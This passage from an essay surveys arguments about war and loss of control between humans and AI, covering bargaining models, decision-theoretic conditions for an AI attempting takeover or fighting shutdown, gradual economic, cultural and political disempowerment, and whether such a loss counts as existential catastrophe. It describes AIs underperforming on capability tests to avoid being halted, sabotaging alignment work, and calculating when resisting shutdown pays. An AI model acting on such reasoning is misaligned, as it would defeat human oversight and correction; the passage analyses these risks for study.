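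The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies reach this kind of understanding, often without talking, by relying on focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a river, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Most of these limits apply to both sides, so a country spares its enemy's civilians partly to protect its own. But an AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be in human cities, where people could not attack them without killing their neighbours.

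The asymmetry between humans and AIs may not be complete. AIs run on chips that need electricity and cooling, and people need electricity too, so both sides might want to spare the grid. But such an understanding usually rests on precedent, and the first war between humans and AIs would have none.

### Goldstein's remedies

Each cause has its own remedies. To reduce disagreement about the odds of winning a war, Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in one, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AIs that weigh evidence as people do. To prevent sudden power shifts, governments could cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.

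Focal points are harder to create. Developers could keep military and civilian AIs clearly separate. Governments could give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war would have borders both sides could respect. Goldstein also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that each side publish a "price list" for attacks. In a conflict between AIs and humans, the list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

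Other proposals aim to reduce the overall risk of conflict. Property and contract rights would let AIs trade with people and give them more to lose from war. Democracies almost never fight one another, so peace might be more likely if AIs took part in existing democracies or had a democratic state of their own. Building AIs with many different designs could make it harder for them to act together.

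Some of these measures work against each other. Giving AIs a state would help them act together, which the variety of designs is meant to prevent. Letting AIs own property and earn money would also make them more powerful, which might bring on the shift that people feared. A cap on capabilities would have to hold across competing companies and countries. Better tests look like the safest place to start, but Mohseni's result about hidden strength applies to them. If people will halt any AI that scores above a certain level, every capable AI has a reason to score below it. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

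### Why a long war needs rough parity

Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and explaining a conflict with much stronger ones doesn't require a theory of bargaining. In the model, as an AI's lead grows, its chance of winning approaches 1 and the damage that people could do approaches zero. If the AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1 per cent of the resources, any deal would leave humanity with between about 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, which is almost the same as defeat.

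A far stronger AI would win quickly or get what it wanted without a war. For a fight to last months or years, each side would have to survive the other's best attacks, which is possible only while the AI's lead is limited.

An AI's physical dependence on people could limit violence against them. An AI might plan better than any general and still need people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. If it killed these workers, its machines would stop. This protection would end once robots could run the whole supply chain.

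Rival AIs could also limit any one system's lead, since those with other goals would have reason to stop it from taking everything. Matthew Barnett expects that a future war of conquest would probably be fought between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs, rather than between AIs and humans. Such a war could be long and terrible without being an AI takeover.

The bargaining model treats war as a single draw from a lottery, so it cannot show how long the fighting would last, but the cause of the war gives some indication. Fighting reveals who is stronger, so a war that began with a disagreement about the odds of winning should become easier to settle as it goes on. Fighting doesn't make an AI's promises more believable, so a war over a power shift might continue until one side could no longer fight. But in the two-round example, humanity attacks only when it is very likely to win, so such a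 war might be short. A long one seems more likely if people saw so much at stake that they attacked at close to even odds.

How long AIs and humans would remain roughly equal in power is disputed. Goldstein describes human-level power as a wide middle range of capabilities, but a commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* disagreed. AI that improved quickly might pass through that range before anyone had time to fight. Rapid progress would make war during the period of parity more likely, but it would also shorten that period.

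Another commenter objected that neither humans nor AIs are likely to form a united side. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. A third commenter compared AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison might hold for a system without goals, but an AI that planned ahead to make paperclips could accept any deal that left it with more paperclips.

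### When seeking takeover is rational

The bargaining model starts with two sides already in conflict. Carlsmith asks what would have to be true before an AI tried to take over. It must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to seize power and then use it. An AI that only wants to fetch a cup of coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover that would last a month.

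Its incentives must also favour the attempt. Carlsmith breaks these down into five factors:

- how much the AI values its best option that does not involve a takeover
- how much it values the world it would control after succeeding
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes trying and failing

Suppose an AI values taking control at 100, failing in the attempt at 0 and its best peaceful option at 20. On average, it gains from an attempt if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If its dislike of lying and killing reduces the value of success to 50, it needs a chance above 40 per cent. If success is worth 100 but the peaceful option is worth 90, it needs a chance above 90 per cent.

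According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk depends heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many routes. If so, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure, and it can probably find a route that breaks none of its rules. Even a slight preference for power would then be enough to motivate a takeover. In an example from Bostrom, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The plan looks much worse if there is a 1 per cent chance that people will catch the AI, shut it down and destroy the paperclip.

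Barnett's main objection, in a comment on Carlsmith's framework, is that the peaceful option may be very good for an AI. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of them. War would use up a lot of resources and could fail. It would also give everyone else a reason to fight back, including AIs that cared nothing for people but had plans of their own. Takeover could therefore be a bad choice even if it were easy. Barnett adds that people already live among powerful strangers who do not share their values and who rarely try to overthrow them.

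One commenter replied to Barnett that the premise of an easy takeover already accounts for losses from war and the risk of failure. Barnett answered that ease is not the issue, because the easier a takeover becomes, the less an AI may gain from it compared with compromise. Another commenter expected a misaligned AI to place almost no value on any future that people would accept. In the example above, the peaceful option would then be worth almost nothing to the AI, so even a small chance of success would justify an attempt at takeover.

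The essay *agi and war* challenges the comparison with human society. Today, people contribute more of the value in production than natural resources and machines do, so a conqueror who kills the population destroys most of what was worth taking. AGI would change that, because machines could do the work and the land would be worth more than the people living on it. Past restraint among humans is therefore weak evidence about how AIs would behave.

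Barnett's case is strongest while several similarly powerful AIs would all lose from a breakdown of law. But they could agree to respect one another's property but not anyone else's. Each might hesitate to set a precedent for excluding others, in case it was excluded next, though humans can't count on that hesitation.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would fight to avoid being switched off. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step, and it values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the previous step's. At each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that people shut it down. If it cooperates, its future is worth about 50 units. If it seizes control, its future is worth 99 units minus whatever it loses by fighting. It therefore fights unless it would lose more than about 49 units. If the chance of a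 shutdown were 0.1 per cent, a loss of just over 8 units would deter it.

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. In the model, an attempted takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ended in shutdown, then with the original 1 per cent risk, an AI that lost nothing from the fighting itself would still benefit from an attempt only if its chance of success were above about 51 per cent. Barnett's point about the risk of failure therefore matters for an AI that is not yet sure of winning.

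### When a stronger AI would trade, tax or steal

Even an AI too strong to fear war might not take everything people own. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants the zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, it buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can flee to a rival AI, it takes only part of what they have. If they can do neither, it taxes them as a far-sighted dictator would, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.

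Whether an AI taxes people or steals from them depends on how patient it is. Suppose theft brings in 100 now and 10 in every later period, while a tax brings in 30 every period. The AI prefers the tax if it values each period at least 78 per cent as much as the one before. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance, since it cannot take goods they have not yet made. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

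This seems to conflict with Saklakov's model, in which far-sighted AIs are the ones that fight. In that model, at a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, an AI that valued each step at only 90 per cent of the one before would not rebel even if rebellion carried no penalty. The conclusions differ because a far-sighted AI has more reason to attack people who might shut it down, but has a reason to keep them alive if they pose no threat and produce something it wants.

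Thompson's result holds only while human output is hard to replace. In the zinc example, if robots could earn 40 per period on the same land once the people were gone, the AI would take everything no matter how patient it was. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that a weaker producer can still be worth trading with because the stronger one has better uses for its time. Mohseni replies that people must add more to the AI's output than the resources they need are worth.

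In Mohseni's model, people's leverage over an AI is the share of its output that it would lose without them, plus the share that they could destroy in a conflict. An AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage is larger than the share of resources they need to live that well. Suppose new technology makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, so that people need only a tenth of them. If the AI would lose 5 per cent of its output without people, and they could destroy another 2 per cent, their leverage is 7 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent they need.

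Mohseni recommends that people preserve their ability to harm AI's interests, since it is the only leverage they will have once AI no longer depends on them. In Saklakov's model, though, an AI has a reason to rebel because people can switch it off. Mohseni's recommendation can be compatible with this model if people are able to punish an attack but are unlikely to shut down an AI that keeps its agreements, and if they convince the AI of this.

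An AI might never need to attack people to take what they have. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and an AI could reduce that amount for people by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had. But an AI with unlimited goals would want everything they had. People could then peacefully agree to terms that left them poorer than before AI existed.

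## How humans could lose control without violence

Companies and governments hand work to software when it is cheaper or better than a person, and each of these decisions can be sensible on its own. Some writers argue that enough of them could together cause humans to lose control without violence and without anyone intending it. In 2016, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described an early version of this idea, an "ascended economy" in which a network of companies runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Paul Christiano published a more detailed scenario in 2019, and Critch published another in 2021.

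### Measurable goals and self-sufficient companies

Christiano's *What failure looks like* begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful to someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning widens this gap because it can test huge numbers of strategies against any target people can measure. Institutions might therefore become far better at raising reported life satisfaction than at helping people live good lives.

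In the story, the measurable stand-ins gradually stop matching what people care about. Companies profit by serving customers, until manipulating customers and capturing regulators becomes more profitable. Investors' shares keep rising in value, but their advisers only make them feel that they are influencing the world. Police forces learn to suppress complaints. At first people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complex, people have to automate the corrections too, and the systems that make them pursue measurable goals of their own. Human reasoning ends up as one weak influence among many. This part of the story does not require any AI to seek power.

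The slower story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about a "production web" of automated companies. Several technology companies sell software that advises managers. The software soon manages staff by itself, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade with one another because they make deals faster than companies that wait for people. With robotic factories, they eventually need nothing from outside the web. They retire nearly all their workers on generous terms. They also switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. The courts can't do much, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and the web sells people excellent goods at very low prices.

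Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and regulators that demand detailed reports. In the last version, some countries attract companies by relaxing their rules, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one whose outcome hardly depends on who takes which step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. Making one company's AI safer might therefore change little, so Critch also recommends reducing the competitive pressure.

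Owners get little attention in either story. The companies in the production web still have boards, and presumably shareholders with a legal right to the profits. It isn't obvious why people who own a booming economy would lose control of it, and this has become the main economic objection to the idea that humans could lose control without violence.

### Control that comes from being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* builds on such stories to make a general argument about societies. It rests on six claims:

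1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
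5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

People exercise explicit control deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and campaigning for new laws. They also have implicit control, which requires no intention. For example, a customer in a rich country can count on finding coffee for sale without anyone voting for it, because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and the customer earns money from some other useful job. This arrangement is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

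Rulers and owners had to keep enough people alive and cooperative for farms, armies and offices to work, and systems that failed to do so eventually collapsed. This need limited how badly people could be treated, but it never guaranteed decent treatment. Slave economies, for example, depended completely on the people they abused. If AI did the work, that limit would disappear.

### Work and wages

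In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into more complicated ones. A sufficiently capable AI could do the complicated jobs too, and employers would have strong reasons to use it. An AI works without rest, and a company with one good AI worker can make a thousand copies. Minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes add to the cost of employing people, while few such rules apply to AI.

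Wages could rise for much of this transition. The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do a growing share of the tasks, Φ, and the economy needs some of every task. Let K be the amount of capital, set the amount of labour at 1, and let A stand for productivity. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the model gives:

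output = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

wage = A(1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)²

These formulas hold until Φ reaches K/(1 + K). After that point, output and wages stay flat unless capital grows. The table shows what happens if A is 0.5 and K stays at 4.6.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 96% |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 71% |
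| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

At first, machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, because the economy produces more of everything else and needs more of those tasks to go with it. Later, wages fall as more workers compete for fewer tasks. By the time machines can do 82 per cent of tasks, wages are about two-thirds below their peak, even though the other 18 per cent still need a person. Output keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only economic growth would not notice the fall in wages.

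In reality, capital also grows, which supports wages. Korinek and Suh simulate how automation and capital growth together affect wages. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. But if automation continues at its historical pace and some tasks are always too hard for machines, wages and output both keep rising. In a fourth simulation, automation surges and then progresses slowly, and wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year.

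*Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates its argument with a curve based on the simulations in which machines end up doing every task. But wages might eventually fall even if some tasks always remained too hard for machines. When Korinek and Suh add a resource to their model that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, its scarcity slows the growth of capital, and wages peak after about ten years. Wages could keep growing, though, if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge. Reserving the work of judges and lawmakers would also directly preserve some human control.

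The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides evidence on how quickly machines are taking over whole jobs. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. Such a rise in 13 months makes it hard to argue that AI can do only fragments of jobs. But the index covers only remote work, and it measures ability, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers or whether freelancers earn less. The clients also still decided what they wanted and wrote the instructions, and the production web would have to replace that work too.

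People may also stop learning skills before AI makes them worthless. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Workers and companies expect AI to take over a task, so they invest less in training for it, and society then needs the AI more. Jedlička discusses a similar mechanism, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, so they withdraw their money and make it fail.

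Computer science may be an early case. *Business Standard* reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes had fallen by more than 12 per cent that autumn. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18 per cent in undergraduate programmes and 27 per cent in graduate programmes. Students seem to be reacting to AI, since the field was recently one of the fastest growing and press coverage links the fall to the loss of entry-level coding jobs. But if those jobs have already gone, students are responding to current conditions as much as to a forecast. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so many of the missing students are probably studying something else. The theory also predicts that a shortage of trained people will push employers further towards AI, but any such shortage would take years to appear.

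### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence and still be rich. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people own or direct falls from 100% to 20%. They would have twice as much as before, but AIs would control the other 80%. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment. Most economic activity might then consist of building data centres and running calculations that serve no human purpose.

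In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop producing goods that only people want. If a family's income doubled while the price of land and energy rose tenfold, it could still afford unlimited AI-made films but might not be able to heat its home. Relative disempowerment could become absolute without any change of policy, as AIs gained more money to bid with.

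Neither condition is necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People can depend on AI without being disempowered, just as they depend on electricity without putting power companies in charge.

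### Culture

Ideas, customs and stories also depend on people to remember them and pass them on. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who use them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. The harm from such ideas has been limited because communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could remove this limit, since an idea that AIs create and repeat to one another can survive without people to pass it on.

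In a small example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to present itself as a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

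People would have good reasons to welcome AI into their culture. An AI companion can offer unlimited patience at any hour, which few friends can. AI can also write songs and stories to suit one person's taste. Once many people use AI for these things, anyone who refuses may find it harder to take part in cultural life. Even relative cultural disempowerment could look like a golden age. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

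*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots for signs of disempowerment, suggests that people will probably compete with users of AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If people working with AI assistants are faster, they could win even if their work expresses values that people working alone would not have chosen. On this account, accepting a chatbot's advice is not in itself a loss of control.

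The music business offers some evidence about how much AI has displaced human culture. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. AI can evidently supply most new music without attracting much of the listening. The figures do not show what listeners would choose on their own, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The figures also exclude songs that people wrote with some help from AI. They do show that a company can limit AI's cultural influence when it wants to, though its competitors might not make the same choice.

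### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Dictatorships also depend on people, for example to staff the secret police.

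AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If most tax came from AI companies, a government could neglect its citizens' education and health without losing much revenue. If AI ran the police and the army, the government would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and it could use surveillance to stop protests before they began. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI to tell them what their rights were. Governments would adopt these systems partly because they work better than officials do, and partly because rival states were adopting them. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians following AI's advice to pass laws that AI had written.

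The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text that AI systems process), gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are rich by world standards and spend heavily on their citizens, but they fit relative disempowerment quite well because their citizens have little say in government. Norway also grew rich from oil but remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. Its example suggests that AI income need not ruin a democracy and supports the paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still need their citizens.

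Force also plays a larger part in a "quiet" loss of control than the word implies. A government that no longer feared revolt might never have to put one down. But if citizens gave up control because the government threatened them with an automated army, the loss of control would be violent.

### How one loss leads to another

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that healthy institutions may not correct failing ones, because failing institutions can influence healthy ones just as effectively. Governments might protect workers from the market, for example, but companies can also use their profits to influence governments. The tobacco industry did this for decades, and influenced public attitudes as well. AI companies could do the same, and the laws they obtained would make them even richer.

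Even a policy that successfully protects people from one loss of control could cause another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, giving it economic power over them, and would lose the influence they had when their taxes funded it. Letting the government protect people from manipulative AI content would give it power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the government would make it more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions.

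The same links could also keep a society healthy, since voters with money and reliable news can defend all three systems. The argument for decline depends on companies, governments and individuals all having reasons to use AI at the same time, which would weaken these defences together. Jedlička objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse.

### The machine economy and its supporters

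Critch has since described the end of this process as extinction by industrial dehumanisation, and in 2024 gave it a 50 per cent chance. He divides industries by whom they serve. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines: mining, materials, property, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people through health care, farming, education, entertainment and care for the environment. Machines don't need hospitals or schools, so once the machine economy can run without human workers, it can keep growing while the human economy shrinks.

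Most people would presumably object, but Critch thinks a minority could be enough. Successionists accept that AI will replace humanity. Some think humanity deserves to disappear, some see AIs as its children, and others care more about getting rich in the meantime. They can invest in the same companies for different reasons. Based on conversations with colleagues, not a survey, Critch guesses that between 1 and 10 per cent of people would go along with the process.

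A small group could gain power through compound growth. For example, successionists might own 5 per cent of all capital and earn 20 per cent a year by automating without regard for human needs, while everyone else earns 10 per cent. If both groups reinvested everything, the successionists would own more than half after about 34 years. AIs that obeyed their owners would not prevent this, because the successionists would be ordering theirs to automate this way.

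The example depends on the difference in returns. Robots could also run farms and hospitals, and serving people should remain profitable as long as people have money to spend. Governments could tax or ban the more dangerous investments. The human economy would be in serious trouble mainly if most people had already lost their income.

### Would trade, ownership or taxes protect people?

One reason for hope is comparative advantage, the principle behind Thompson's case for trade between people and a superintelligence. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds, in a formal economic model, that comparative advantage would protect jobs but not labour's share of income. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Likely examples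 are producing energy, moving goods and maintaining order. Other work is supplementary, such as hospitality or crafts.

If only people did a bottleneck task, its output would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the whole economy back. Automating it would eventually become profitable. People could still work, but no employer would pay them more than the cost of having a machine do the same job. If the computing power needed to replace a worker could earn $10,000 a year elsewhere, the worker's wage could not rise above $10,000, even in an economy a thousand times larger. Labour's share of income would therefore fall towards zero as the economy grew.

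Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains would have 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. Computing power would have to double about 16 times to match the brains, or about 23 times at the higher estimate.

Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe. The results may differ partly because they compare wages to different starting points. In the table above, the wage after full automation is far below the wage under partial automation, but the same as the wage with no automation.

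Fortune (2026) reported the model's more hopeful implication that much of today's work might never be important enough to automate. That would help people who want a job, but it would do less to help humans keep control. If people did only supplementary work, a strike would give them little leverage, because growth would continue even if they all stopped working.

Two papers dispute the claim that AI would take over all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that seeing, moving and handling objects take machines far more computing power than logic does. If automating some essential physical work would take too much of the available computing power, people could keep doing that work for a long time, and their share of income would not vanish. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to set goals, check results and accept legal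 liability, because AI work that nobody checks can look useful while it damages the economy. People would then remain powerful if they could do the checking. *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, predicts that AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for human oversight to be effective.

Human ownership is a stronger objection, because it holds even if nobody has a job. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), points out that if AIs earn no wages and own nothing, all the income they produce goes to human owners. Even if AIs did earn wages, competition among their many copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. People with money would also still decide which culture to pay for. Davidson expects this to make a small number of people extremely rich, but sees no reason for humanity as a whole to lose its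 economic power.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree about the inequality. In the past, capital and labour depended on each other. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so the rich could not pull ahead forever. If robots can use the hammers, this limit disappears. Albrecht (2026), who disputes their conclusions in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, reports that they see a progressive global tax on capital as almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

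Most people own little capital, so if wages fell too low to live on, they would depend on public payments funded by taxes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate by Barnett of a 33 per cent chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 per cent chance within a century. People would not go hungry if everyone received a generous public income. But anyone living entirely on that income would have no other means of support if a government stopped paying it, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more.

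Owners might also keep their property but lose their influence. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, says that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings also went from holding absolute power to being figureheads, but they lost much of that power through civil war, revolution and execution, and later monarchs had seen what could happen if they resisted. The aristocrats are the better example of losing control without violence, since nobody had to attack them.

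Modern owners might start to lose control by following good advice from AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines a company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plunge because the AI's strategy was better. The board still has the legal right to decide, but using it has become very expensive. Davidson replies that following a well-aligned AI could give people more control over what happens to them, as following a good doctor's advice does. Truthful AI advisers would also warn leaders who were about to lose power, and those leaders would have strong reasons to prevent it.

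Much therefore depends on what "aligned" means. Thousands of AIs could each do exactly what their companies asked and still compete in ways that left everyone worse off. Davidson accepts that something like this could happen without any AI seeking power, but finds it much more convincing if the few people who own capital and control AI keep their influence. To make the best case that everyone could lose influence, Davidson imagines about 20 competing AI companies whose customers come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on honest AIs keep some wealth, but they start fewer companies and become a shrinking minority. Davidson doubts that this would last, since millions of AIs could be working on alignment. Each advance would make the next one easier, provided the AIs were aligned well enough to make progress. Otherwise the work would stall, because the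 AIs either sabotaged it or had no motive to help. Davidson thinks people would probably notice AIs that merely weren't trying, but allows that the problem could persist.

If Davidson is right, the most likely non-violent outcome is a world in which a few people own nearly everything and their AIs obey them. Most of humanity would have lost its influence, but no AI would have taken over. Whether the loss was permanent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the word, would depend on whether the owners could ever have a reason to share power again or anyone else could force them to.

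## Whether a bloodless loss of control is an existential catastrophe

The argument that losing control peacefully would be an existential catastrophe has four premises:

1. A permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe.
2. People who cannot influence what happens cannot realise that potential themselves.
3. People who lose control by the quiet path never get it back.
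4. Those who make the decisions afterwards will not realise humanity's potential for them.

If all four premises are true, a non-violent loss of control ends in an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Premise 1 follows from Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. Premise 3 is a prediction, and it would be false if, for example, people could still vote to take decisions back from AIs that would obey them. Davidson's reasoning points to an outcome in which a few rich people still give the orders. The argument does not cover that outcome, because premise 2 is false of those people. A permanent oligarchy might also be an existential catastrophe, but humans would still be in control.

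*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a shorter version of the argument that hardly needs premise 4. It calls relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", even if people live as well as they do today, because they can no longer direct resources towards ends they have chosen. If choosing is itself part of humanity's potential, even a kind AI could not fulfil that part for people. If potential means only how good people's lives are, it doesn't matter who arranges them, and the argument still needs premise 4.

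The paper also compares powerless people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because much of its horror comes from the cattle's poor living conditions and early deaths. A well-loved pet is closer to a person who is powerless but comfortable, and people disagree much more about whether a pet's life would be terrible for a human.

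### The second route, through extinction

A non-violent loss of control could also end in extinction, if absolute disempowerment deprived people of the land, water and energy they need to live. Bales points out that people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the decisions that affect its survival. Handing those decisions to AIs that don't care would remove a safeguard.

The danger depends on the AIs' goals. A trading system that only has to give advice on one share within the next minute needs very few resources. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could use the whole planet's resources. Many systems that each need few resources could also do great damage together, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field.

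Even AIs that wanted everything might leave Earth alone if people kept weapons so destructive that taking the planet was not worth the risk. Bales suggests this as one reason selfish AIs might let a small human civilisation flourish. In the flash economy story, however, people agree to give up their nuclear weapons before they realise they need them.

More has to go wrong on this second route, because people must lose the means to live as well as their influence. But the argument for it doesn't depend on any theory of human potential. Mass starvation is terrible on almost any moral view, so people unmoved by the four premises may still find this argument convincing.

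### Does a catastrophe need a decisive moment?

Ord's definition seems to leave room for gradual catastrophes, but he also writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where humanity failed. Kasirzadeh takes this to mean a sudden and overwhelming event, and objects that disasters can also build up slowly. Greenhouse gas emissions, for example, can together change the climate irreversibly, even though no single emission does. Ord similarly contrasts nuclear war, which could come suddenly, with climate change, which is continuous and delayed. Kasirzadeh complains that nobody had applied this point to existential risks from AI.

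The dispute is partly about the meaning of "decisive". The word can mean sudden, or it can mean settling the outcome, which an event can do without anyone noticing at the time. Elsewhere Ord describes losing potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could happen overnight or over a century. Kasirzadeh's own scenario has a decisive event in the second sense, since it ends with a trigger that sets off the collapse.

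Gradual disempowerment is a harder case for Ord's wording because it might have no trigger. Suppose humanity's chance of ever regaining control falls by a tenth each year, starting from certainty. The chance drops below half in the seventh year and below 1 per cent in the 44th. No single year stands out as the one in which humanity failed, but by the end its future is almost certainly lost.

Requiring a decisive moment would therefore exclude some losses that are as large and permanent as the ones it includes. If existential catastrophes matter because of their effect on the future, it is hard to see why how quickly a loss happens should determine whether it counts.

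### What makes extinction bad

Some philosophers reject the idea behind premise 1, that losing humanity's potential is bad in itself. The philosopher Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as others separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. They disagree about whether anything else is bad about it:

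- **Equivalence views:** extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Once nobody is left, nobody is harmed by humanity's absence.
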